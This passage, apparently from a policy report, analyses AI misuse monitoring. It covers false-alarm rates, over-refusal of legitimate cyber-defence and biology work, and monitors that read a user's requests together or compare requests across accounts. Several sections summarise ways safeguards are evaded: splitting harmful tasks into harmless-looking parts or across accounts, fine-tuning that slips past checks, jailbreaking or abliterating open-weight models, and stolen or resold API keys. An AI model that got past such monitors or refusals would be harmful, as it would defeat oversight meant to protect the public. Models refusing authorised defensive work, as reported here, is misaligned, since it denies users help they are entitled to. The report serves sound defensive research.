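The second check reads about 51,000 conversations instead of 10 million, so it can cost nearly 200 times as much per conversation as the first check for the same total. That is a good reason to use a strong model for it. At ten minutes per flag, human reviewers would need about 8,500 hours to go through the first check's flags, but only about 230 hours for the flags left after the second. A provider should probably pay for a good second check before it hires many more reviewers. It still needs some reviewers, because more than a third of the remaining flags are wrong and an automatic ban would punish the wrongly flagged customers.

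This calculation assumes that the two checks make fairly different mistakes. If both react to the same alarming words, the second might keep 10% of the false flags instead of 1%, and only 15% of the final flags would be right. The second check also throws out 95 real cases. Missing those may be acceptable for petty fraud, but for biological weapons a provider might prefer to block at the first flag and accept the false alarms.

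Published tests can make monitors look more practical than they are. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared 17 monitor set-ups and allowed each to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations. That limit is reasonable for comparing monitors, but a 10% rate would produce about a million false alarms in 10 million conversations.

### How often safeguards block legitimate work

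False alarms fall mostly on people whose work resembles abuse. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition, so every request was legitimate. The three models tested refused 12.2% of them overall. The most safety-focused model refused 19.5%, and an open-source one refused 6.6%.

Vocabulary was the best predictor of a refusal. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. Saying that the work was authorised didn't remove the effect. Vocabulary is a poor way to detect abuse, since defenders need these words to describe the threats they face, and an attacker can avoid them.

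A similar problem arises in biology. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that concealed a hazard. One routine task was to design molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as a developer of antivenom might. One hazardous task was to help produce a protein that the agent could recognise as a toxin only from an attached file.

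Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% for the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% for the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Most refusals came from the provider's filter before the model had done any work. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model refused another 4%.

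Some of the routine tasks carry some risk, so a cautious provider might reasonably refuse them. But a filter that blocks routine tasks more often than the concealed hazards is hard to defend. When asked to judge the tasks instead of doing them, some agents recognised hazards they had otherwise missed. The improvement was small and uncertain, partly because the filters blocked so many of these requests too.

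Refusing more often doesn't necessarily make a model better at recognising danger. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) used 47 sets of three protein-design prompts that differed mainly in their target. The targets in each set were a harmless human protein, a protein from a more dangerous organism, and either a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen. Across 19 models, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

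The researchers scored each model by taking the share of highest-risk prompts it refused minus the share of harmless prompts it refused. A model that refuses everything or refuses nothing scores zero. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and refused the highest-risk prompts no more often.

This score goes up when a model refuses some scientists who should get help, because even the highest-risk prompts describe legitimate research. It is better evidence of whether a model detects a difference in risk than of whether it makes the right decision.

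### Where providers draw the line

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Prohibited requests, such as those for ransomware, help attackers much more than defenders. The company admits that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as evading security software. Its classifiers also block a large fraction of low-risk requests and some benign ones. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, because a request has to look clearly safe to get through.

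Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, the August update reduced biology-related blocks by about 85%. Patients and students benefited most. Fable 5 still blocked requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists couldn't rely on it.

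The improvement suggests that spending on better classifiers can help many honest users fairly quickly. It is less clear how much such spending can help researchers whose legitimate work is close to dangerous work. To develop the blood-pressure drug captopril, for instance, scientists had to isolate toxic parts of snake venom. For such users, Anthropic has a separate programme that gives verified life scientists looser safeguards.

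A provider can also reduce the harm from each false alarm. When Fable 5's biology classifier fires, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers instead. A student may barely notice the switch, but a specialist loses the ability they were paying for. Tech Jack Solutions reports an early Anthropic figure that such switches happen in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate can still be very high among security workers and biologists.

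Researchers have proposed more precise ways to draw the line. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, divide biology into three sets:

- a narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, which models should refuse to discuss with general users
- riskier research that models should discuss only with verified scientists
- all other biology, including harmless questions about dangerous subjects, which models should always answer

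*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging a hacking request by how much it contributes to an attack, how much harm that attack could do, how technically complex the work is, how much it helps defenders, and how often legitimate users need it. Explicit criteria like these would be better than reacting to words. But they can't distinguish between two people who make the same request, so a provider that wants to help one and refuse the other also needs identity checks or evidence from the rest of the account.

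### Harm that no single example contains

Many safeguards judge one training example or one conversation at a time. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) argues that no such safeguard can always prevent malicious fine-tuning. Harm can lie in how examples relate to one another, even when each is something an honest customer might have sent. A filter that checks the examples separately can't detect that harm, and one strict enough to reject them anyway will also reject a lot of ordinary data.

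The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, demonstrated this on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Their fine-tuned models answered harmful multiple-choice questions and evaded both OpenAI's checks and a stronger monitor the researchers had built, which had caught earlier attacks. A multiple-choice answer contains very little information, so the experiment doesn't show that an abuser could get long instructions this way.

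A provider might still be able to detect abuse by judging many examples together, though Davies and colleagues expect this to be difficult because training sets can be very large and an abuser can mix in unrelated requests. Auditing agents might also help, since they can look for patterns in a whole dataset and question the finished model. Either way, a provider probably needs checks at several stages, because Li and colleagues found that defences built for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stop attacks at another.

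### Judging a customer's requests together

An abuser can also split up a task without any fine-tuning. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested this in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025) with 50 hazardous multiple-choice biology questions. They had a weak model with no safeguards break each question into harmless-looking parts, send those to a stronger model and combine the answers. GPT-5 got only 1.3% of the questions right when asked directly, mostly because it refused to answer, and about half right when asked in parts.

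The parts were hard to recognise individually. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, detected them with an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.71 for ordinary jailbreaks. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing would get 0.5. Training Llama Guard on examples of both attacks raised its AUC to 0.76 for the parts and 0.89 for ordinary jailbreaks.

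They then tried to judge users instead of individual requests. The simplest method is to read a user's most recent requests together, but an abuser can defeat it by sending enough harmless requests that the harmful ones are no longer among the most recent. Their own method scores every request and keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious in a buffer, however old they are. A language model then reads the buffer and decides whether the user is abusive.

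With the buffer, Llama-3-70B's AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86, while the fine-tuned Llama Guard's rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. This suggests that a provider should use a fairly strong model to read the buffer. Harmless requests remained a problem, because a user who sends enough of them will fill part of the buffer with false alarms. The method also assumes that the provider can link all of a person's requests to one stable account.

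In 2025, Yueh-Han Chen and others took a related approach, using a monitor that rereads a conversation as it grows and checks whether the requests together serve a harmful goal. Pramod and colleagues retested a prompt from that work alongside other designs, on simulated conversations in which a user splits up a harmful task. The table gives results for one monitoring model, Gemma 4 26B, when it was allowed to flag at most 10% of harmless conversations. The last column counts a conversation only if the first flag came between the AI agent's first harmful commitment and the point when the harmful goal was completed.

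| What the monitor judges | Harmful conversations caught | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| Current message alone | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| All messages so far | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| Requests and tool results so far (Chen's prompt) | 94.4% | 13.6% |
| Agent's latest action, in light of all messages | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Suspicious passages that a first model has picked out | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Reading the whole conversation clearly helps. The timing looks bad mainly because the monitors flagged too early, often at steps that prepared for the harm without causing it. Early flags matter a lot if the provider stops the agent at the first one, since that may interrupt someone who has done nothing wrong, but less if a flag only sends the account for review.

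The monitors also flagged many conversations in which the agent refused to help. In one comparison, most of the monitoring models flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations that ended when the agent refused the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms because no harm followed. An investigator might disagree, since a refused request for help with theft is still evidence about the person who made it. Before measuring false alarms, a provider therefore needs to decide whether it is looking for harmful actions or harmful customers.

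All of these conversations are artificial. A single language model wrote the agents' messages and simulated their tools, so the monitors may do worse on real traffic.

### Looking across accounts

The hardest case is an abuser who gives each part of a task to a different account. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built such an attack for hacking puzzles and found that an ordinary monitor caught it about 20% of the time at modest false-alarm rates. Their defence has four steps:

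1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
2. A program turns the request and its context into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The program groups it with similar requests from any account, and each group keeps a record of its most suspicious members.
4. If a request is suspicious enough, or its group has accumulated enough evidence, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to block the new one.

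Few requests reach the fourth step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay. To test the system, the researchers hid attacks among harmless conversations, mostly with programming agents. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the system detected 81.1% to 87.2% of attacks and wrongly blocked 2.35% to 3.09% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor detected 75.0% of attacks and had a false alarm rate of 2.72%. At a hundred to one, the system detected 65.8% of attacks and the ordinary monitor 55%, both with a false alarm rate of 1.47%.

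The advantage is real, but it shrank as abuse became rarer, and even the harder test had a much higher share of abuse than a real service probably has. If 1 in 10,000 of 10 million conversations is abusive, a false-alarm rate of 1.47% means about 147,000 false alarms. A provider could use this system to choose accounts for a second check, but shouldn't ban anyone based on its results alone.

Six people then spent two months attacking the system with full knowledge of how it worked. The system also caught ordinary jailbreaks well, because attackers kept reusing variants of the same trick, even when they switched accounts. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that someone who works hard enough to disguise how their requests are related can still avoid detection.

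### Whether repeated attempts give an abuser away

Supporters of monitoring can reply that a provider doesn't have to catch every attempt. Suppose a check catches only 20% of abusive conversations, wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones, and treats each conversation independently. If the provider reviews any account with at least three flags in 20 conversations, it will review 79% of abusers who make 20 attempts, but only about 1 in 7,500 honest users. If 1 in 10,000 accounts is abusive, 37% of the reviewed accounts will belong to abusers, whereas only 0.4% of individual flags would be correct.

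This is a strong argument for recording flags by account, even when the check that produces them is weak. But false alarms tend to fall on the same accounts. A defender whose work triggers a flag in 12.2% of conversations, the rate at which models refused requests from the cyber-defence competition, has a 45% chance of at least three flags in 20 conversations. Counting flags would therefore pick out many security professionals as well as criminals. The provider can reduce this problem by checking what the flagged requests have in common, or by applying a separate standard to customers whose work it has verified.

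Misses aren't independent either, because a check that fails to detect the harm in one well-disguised request will probably miss it in the next. The hacker who broke into at least 14 companies triggered only about one policy flag per 100 sessions. That is not much above the false-alarm rate assumed here, so counting flags alone would hardly have distinguished him from an honest user.

The reply also fails when an abuser uses each account only a few times, unless the provider can link the accounts. It works much better against a scammer, who has to keep using the model to make money, than against someone who needs a single dangerous answer about a pathogen.

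## Whether abusers can switch to open-weight models

A provider that bans an abuser can't stop that person from downloading another company's open-weight model. How much harm the ban prevents depends on how much less capable open-weight models are than closed ones, and on whether banned users bother to switch.

Researchers have measured the gap between open-weight and closed models mostly in hacking. They usually express it in months, by finding an older closed model that does about as well as a new open one and comparing their release dates.

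### The gap in hacking up to July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Each model had five attempts at 70 short tasks in areas such as web security and cryptography. The easiest tasks needed only a technical background, and the hardest were meant for people with ten or more years in security. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

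AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence than the short tasks because AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

The overall estimate is therefore a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months in AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. AISI warns that this narrowing doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

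The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used different tests and a more formal way to combine them. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the chance that model i solves task j is:

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ turns the difference into a probability of success. If ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, which lets it compare models that attempted somewhat different tasks. It estimated that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, as AISI had found on its short tasks. Across all subjects, GLM-5.2's ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

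The two institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, shortly before the planned release of its weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, so by July an open model could sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network by itself once someone had given it a way in. A real company would be harder to attack, because the simulation has no defenders and nothing happens when the attacker sets off an alarm.

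Open models also cost less to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker can partly make up for a weaker model by running it more often. The best closed model completed the attack in seven of ten runs, so Kimi K3 would be cheaper per success if each run cost less than a seventh as much. But repeated failures on a real network give its owner more chances to notice the attack.

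### What changed with GLM-5.3

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August 2026, after its two-week delay. A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of this ability.

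Blanco reports in *GLM-5.3* (2026) that Anthropic counted 50 working browser exploits from GLM-5.3 in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. The difference of six could easily be due to chance. If the comparison is fair, an open model caught up with Mythos Preview in under five months.

Anthropic's test of a rival's model deserves some suspicion, because Anthropic benefits if governments and customers consider Z.ai careless. But the result is also unflattering to Anthropic, because a free model nearly equals one it had considered too dangerous to release, though by then Anthropic had the stronger Mythos 5.

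Results from other organisations make the finding more believable. Several of these organisations used ExploitBench, which tests a model on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable version and its patch, then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. The score is the share of possible steps it achieves, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses.

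| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% | UK AISI / CAISI |
| Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | CAISI |
| Mythos 5 | Closed | 78.0% | Z.ai's comparison |

The figures for GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 come from an article by the journalists Baptista and Chen. Z.ai used a different set-up from CAISI's and combined results from three versions of each task, which tends to raise a score. Even so, Z.ai and Anthropic both put GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview, despite their opposing interests.

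The highest level on ExploitBench is being able to run any code on the target. Anthropic reports that in an earlier comparison, Mythos Preview reached this level for 21 of the 41 flaws, while no other model reached it for any flaw in the standard set-ups. In July, Kimi K3 also did not reach it for any of the 41.

Government tests support Anthropic's view that GLM-5.3 is a large step beyond earlier open models. CAISI's assessment of September 17, which Fasano and colleagues cite, found that it was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to write exploits had more than doubled since the previous model, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). That fits the rise from 21.4% to 54.4% in the table. Neither finding establishes that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview, and the evidence for that comparison still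 comes mainly from the two companies.

GLM-5.3 looks less impressive in longer attacks. The security research company Irregular tested it on 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which it had to choose a route through a network and recover from failures. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

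More time also seems to help GLM-5.3 less than it helps Mythos 5. In a timed test that Baptista and Chen also describe, Z.ai counted how many tasks in developing attacks each model finished. Between two hours and six, GLM-5.3's total rose by 25, from 105 to 130, while Mythos 5's rose by 66, from 181 to 247.

Scores for finding flaws are harder to interpret. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8%, but this benchmark uses flaws that are already public. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and found that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful GLM-5.3 runs it examined. A model that has memorised the original program can detect the planted change. This doesn't help an attacker find an unknown flaw, because that flaw is in the original too. Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code in the same way, so memorisation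 probably inflates the scores of both open-weight and closed models without necessarily changing the gap between them.

### The gap that an abuser faces

These comparisons understate how attractive open models are to abusers. CAISI switched off the closed models' classifiers to measure their full ability, but when the public uses Fable 5, the classifiers are on and block requests to write exploits. For someone without a good jailbreak, GLM-5.3 may already be more useful for writing exploits.

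In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks all failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 refused none of its scenarios. No government body has published the same measurement as Anthropic, but government findings on other open models also suggest weak safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's ten exploit-writing tasks, and Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting attacks.

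CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are a little more favourable when the user states a malicious purpose. The model refused most of 30 such requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), refusals did not stop hackers on Russian-language forums, some of whom got past them by claiming to be defending a company. Someone who holds the weights can also remove the refusals, and training meant to prevent this has so far mostly failed. Differences in how well open models refuse should therefore matter only for abusers who don't remove the refusals.

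Running a large model is more of an obstacle. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they take up about 320 gigabytes of memory, many times what most home computers have. The Mythos-level model on everyone's desk that Lawfare envisions is still some way off. But CAISI ran the lower-precision version of GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips in the cloud, and a criminal group could rent the same chips.

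Many abusers would probably find it easier to pay a company per request to run an open model than to run one themselves. Such a company can see what its customers ask for, much as OpenAI or Anthropic can. If it monitored those requests and shared the identities of banned accounts, some of the people who left a closed model would face the same checks. This would not affect skilled groups with their own servers, but it could reduce switching to open models among everyone else, and it seems underfunded.

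### Biology

AISI's estimate for hacking is measured in months. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for biology, and AISI says its results don't support conclusions about other fields.

In general science, the gap looks small. In CAISI's tests on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 got 91.4% right and Mythos Preview 92.9%, a difference smaller than the margin of error. On FrontierScience, a set of harder olympiad questions, the scores were 74.5% and 83.0%. These scores are a poor guide to how much a model would help someone make biological weapons, because an attacker has to get laboratory work right as well as know facts.

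OpenAI's worst-case test is more relevant, since the retrained gpt-oss roughly equalled the closed model o3 in biology. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and gpt-oss that August, which would make the gap between closed and open models about four months. But most abusers couldn't match the special training OpenAI gave gpt-oss for the test, and both models are now old.

The evidence is better on whether open-weight models will answer harmful requests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese ones. The test didn't check whether the answers were correct, and a detailed wrong answer could waste a would-be attacker's time, so the results are a better measure of the model's safeguards than of the danger it poses.

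Filtering the training data works better for biology than for hacking, so developers of open-weight models could use it to widen the gap between their models and closed ones more in biology than in hacking. But a single leading developer that didn't filter would undo this, because abusers need only one suitable model.

### The supply of altered models

Someone who wants a model without refusals can usually download one instead of making it. The AI news site Transformer reported on November 11, 2026 that in July, Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, listed more than 6,500 models tagged "uncensored" or similar. Many such models are abliterated, meaning someone has altered the weights so that the model no longer refuses requests.

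The number gives only a rough idea of the supply. It counts uploads, so copies of one model in different sizes or file formats count separately, and it misses models whose makers chose a less obvious tag. It is also a poor measure of use, since one popular model could matter more than thousands that nobody downloads. Some people want an uncensored model for fiction, and older or smaller models may not help a serious attacker much.

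Hugging Face evidently tolerates models without refusals in general, since thousands of them carry public labels that its staff can search, though Transformer's report describes one removal. A site that took down every such model would have to decide how to treat base models, which have never had refusal training, and models that scientists alter to study how refusals work. A narrower policy could remove models that their makers advertise for crime or have trained on harmful material.

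Makers of tools that remove refusals can argue, with some justification, that the tools help legitimate users whose requests cautious models refuse. Models refused about one in eight legitimate requests in the cyber-defence competition, and Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 during a break-in because American models refused its requests. But Hugging Face didn't need an altered version of GLM-5.2. If the original model will already do most legitimate security work, removing its remaining refusals mainly helps people whose requests it would refuse as malicious.

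Taking down altered models would do fairly little against hacking as long as the original models help with it so readily. Takedowns could do more where the originals refuse, or where someone has trained a model to produce one kind of harmful material, such as sexual images of children.

### What attackers seem to be doing

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, 2026).

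Nathan Lambert had earlier doubted that open models would soon match closed ones at hacking. According to Blanco, he pointed out on October 6 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, although its weights had been available for more than a month. He thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

The two warnings came after Lambert's remark, so they don't show that he was wrong at the time. The rise began soon after GLM-5.3's weights came out, which suggests a link, but neither warning attributes the rise to the model. The British agency also mentions resold access, and attackers' tools were improving at the same time.

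The agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. This is consistent with criminals using AI for work they already knew how to do, such as writing phishing messages or trying known flaws on many targets. For such work, the gap between GLM-5.3 and the best closed model hardly matters, because much weaker open models are good enough. A provider therefore probably prevents less harm by banning an ordinary scammer than by keeping an attacker from using a model to find and exploit new flaws.

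Some people have considered switching. In June, hackers were exchanging advice about GLM-5.2, and an analyst at the security company Halcyon told Axios that criminals could use it instead of buying malicious chatbots or stolen access keys from each other. Google has documented at least one group that installed an open-weight model inside its victims' cloud systems.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe expects a larger change, although he has argued elsewhere that AI has so far favoured defenders. He argues that no single task holds back the criminal economy, so a private AI agent could speed up many parts of it at once. Attackers could supervise several hacking agents without any provider seeing them.

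But abusers who have an open-weight model may not be able to use it well. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that much of the AI-made malware then in circulation wasn't very good, and that criminals' skill hadn't caught up with their ambitions. Abusers also keep using closed models despite the bans. The market for stolen accounts is good evidence of this, since people wouldn't pay for access if a free model served them equally well. Displacement to open-weight models is therefore probably far from complete, at least among attackers who value convenience or want the strongest model.

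### Why it is hard to trace an attack to a model

When someone misuses a closed model, the provider has the account, the prompts and the answers, which is why Anthropic's reports are so detailed. When someone runs an open model on a private server, only the attacker has these records. The victim may have network logs and some malicious code, but the code is weak evidence of AI use because competent people write the same code without it.

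Most publicly reported cases come from companies that monitor their own closed models, so a criminal who switches to an open model tends to stop appearing in the reports. The reports therefore make closed models look more important to attackers than they are.

The style of code or messages can give an investigator an unreliable hint about which model produced them. A model trained on another model's answers can pick up that model's habits, so an investigator might blame the wrong one. The security company Graphistry, for example, suspected that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 partly on answers from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Fine-tuning can also change a model's style.

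Lambert's observation is consequently weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose criminals had used GLM-5.3 in 20 serious attacks by early October, and each attack had a chance q of being publicly traced to the model by then. The chance of hearing about none of them is:

P(none) = (1 − q)²⁰

The chance of silence after 20 attacks is 36% if q is 5%, and about 1% if q is 20%. The value of q is unknown, but it was probably low, because investigators had had less than six weeks. Anthropic took two months to disclose the 2025 espionage campaign, even though it had the attackers' prompts.

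A lack of evidence doesn't show that the attacks happened, either. If investigators examine many serious break-ins over the next year and still find no sign of open models, Lambert's position will be much stronger.

### Evidence that would settle it

Attackers' computers would provide the most direct evidence. When police seize a machine or researchers obtain a hacker's working files, they can look for model weights, saved prompts and the software used to run a model. This is how OALABS learned which closed models one hacker had used. If police forces and incident-response companies recorded these findings in a common format, they could publish the share of cases that involved open models and the number of cases with enough evidence to tell.

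To measure displacement, researchers need to know what people do after a ban. A provider could give the server addresses and malware samples linked to a banned group to investigators, who could check months later whether the group was still active and what it was using. If a group stopped attacking, that would be evidence that bans work. But some groups would only appear to have stopped because they had changed their infrastructure, so the study would need to track victims as well as accounts.

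If GLM-5.3 is responsible for much of the rise, attacks that depend on writing difficult exploits should have increased more after the end of August than attacks that older open models could already handle. Researchers could also test this, and repeat the comparison when the next strong open model is released. They would have to separate out attacks made with stolen access to closed models, which could produce the same pattern.

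## Whether stolen and resold accounts defeat access controls

Identity checks, bans and rate limits all apply to accounts, so they work only if the person who opened an account is the one using it. When someone steals or resells access, a provider may know who owns the account but not who is sending the requests.

### How access leaks

Software usually reaches a closed model with an API key, a long password that it sends with every request. The provider bills the key's owner, no matter who uses it. Programmers sometimes publish keys by mistake, and thieves get others through phishing or badly configured systems. AI agents can also expose keys. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found 572 strings that looked like API keys in posts by 101 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The scan only matched patterns, so some of the strings may have been fake or expired.

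Thieves can also steal the login details for a company's cloud system and run models there. Another target is the AI gateway, a program that passes a company's requests to several models and holds the keys for them. In *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, Microsoft researchers Gund and Maniath (2026) describe attackers who broke into gateways and collected the credentials.

Attackers find exposed model servers quickly. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoy model servers that a fraud-detection company put online. The first malicious request arrived within five hours, and over four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 internet addresses. Only about 6% of the addresses sent requests for a model to write something, and most requests checked what was available.

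Other accounts are fraudulent from the start. Sellers register them in bulk, often to collect free credit, or pay for them with stolen cards. Resellers then pool accounts from several sources and give each customer a separate key. They forward customers' requests through their own server, so the provider sees only that server.

### What Google and Mandiant found

The report that Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant published on November 2, 2026 draws on break-ins Mandiant investigated that year at financial, retail, technology and transport companies. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million before the victim cut off access. In one case, according to Sugue, the attackers made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, an average of more than 17 a second.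 Companies are more likely to call Mandiant after a large loss, so these figures are a poor guide to the typical theft.

Google also describes a division of labour in which some criminals break in and steal access, while others run "LLM Mixers", gateways that combine stolen keys and sell the use of them. Arresting one thief therefore does little to a reseller with other suppliers. The reseller that left one company with a bill of almost $1 million charged $60 a month, a price it could offer only because somebody else was paying for the usage. It would have needed nearly 17,000 monthly payments to cover that bill.

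Some buyers use stolen API keys to attack other people. In *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026), the security company Bitsight describes a hacking tool for sale on a criminal forum. The buyer supplies stolen keys and a list of targets, and an AI agent scans the targets for weaknesses while the keys' owners pay for its usage. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but Bitsight couldn't verify this.

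### The resale market in China

Anthropic and OpenAI don't allow people in China to use their models, which has created a large market for resold access. *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, Dagher and Xiao, 2026), a Lawfare investigation, describes about six businesses in one Beijing office building that sell access to Claude and ChatGPT. That count comes from one occupant of the building, according to The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. Resellers like these advertise openly, take payment in yuan and forward requests through accounts registered abroad.

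Resold access typically costs 70 to 90% less than the official price, according to Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*. Lenhard (2026) tracked 49 resellers for *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* and found discounts of up to 97.8%. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or roughly $60.

The number of relay servers suggests a big market. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days of scanning, and later more than 80,000. A server count is only a rough guide to the number of customers, because some developers run a relay just for themselves.

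Qian explains that resellers keep prices low by collecting free credit, buying unused allowances, and dividing one flat-rate subscription among several people. Some send requests to a weaker model than the customer paid for. Developers also say resellers sell saved conversations as training data, but Qian couldn't confirm how common this is.

There is better evidence that some resellers supply a different model from the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 resold connections with a method that identifies a model from its answers, and 11 did not match the advertised model. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 83.82% right through Google and about 37% through the three resellers tested. Someone who buys access to a dangerous model may therefore get a much less capable one.

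Most customers for stolen and resold accounts seem to be students, researchers and programmers who want a good model cheaply. The size of the market is therefore a poor measure of how many people want to do harm, but the many ordinary customers make the harmful ones harder to find.

### What resale does to each control

A ban costs a reseller little if the account has already paid for itself. Suppose an account costs c and brings in m a day from the customers using it. The reseller makes a profit if the account lasts longer than:

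break-even time = c / m

A $50 account that serves five customers, each paying $60 a month, brings in $10 a day, so it pays for itself in five days. A $500 account would take 50 days. Bans therefore hurt resellers much more when the provider finds accounts quickly or makes them expensive to replace. Qian says suppliers can set up a replacement within hours.

Bans can also send people to resellers. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that Claude users in China often lose their accounts without warning, and that this has helped the underground market grow. Someone banned from a private account may return through a reseller's pool of accounts, where the provider knows less about them.

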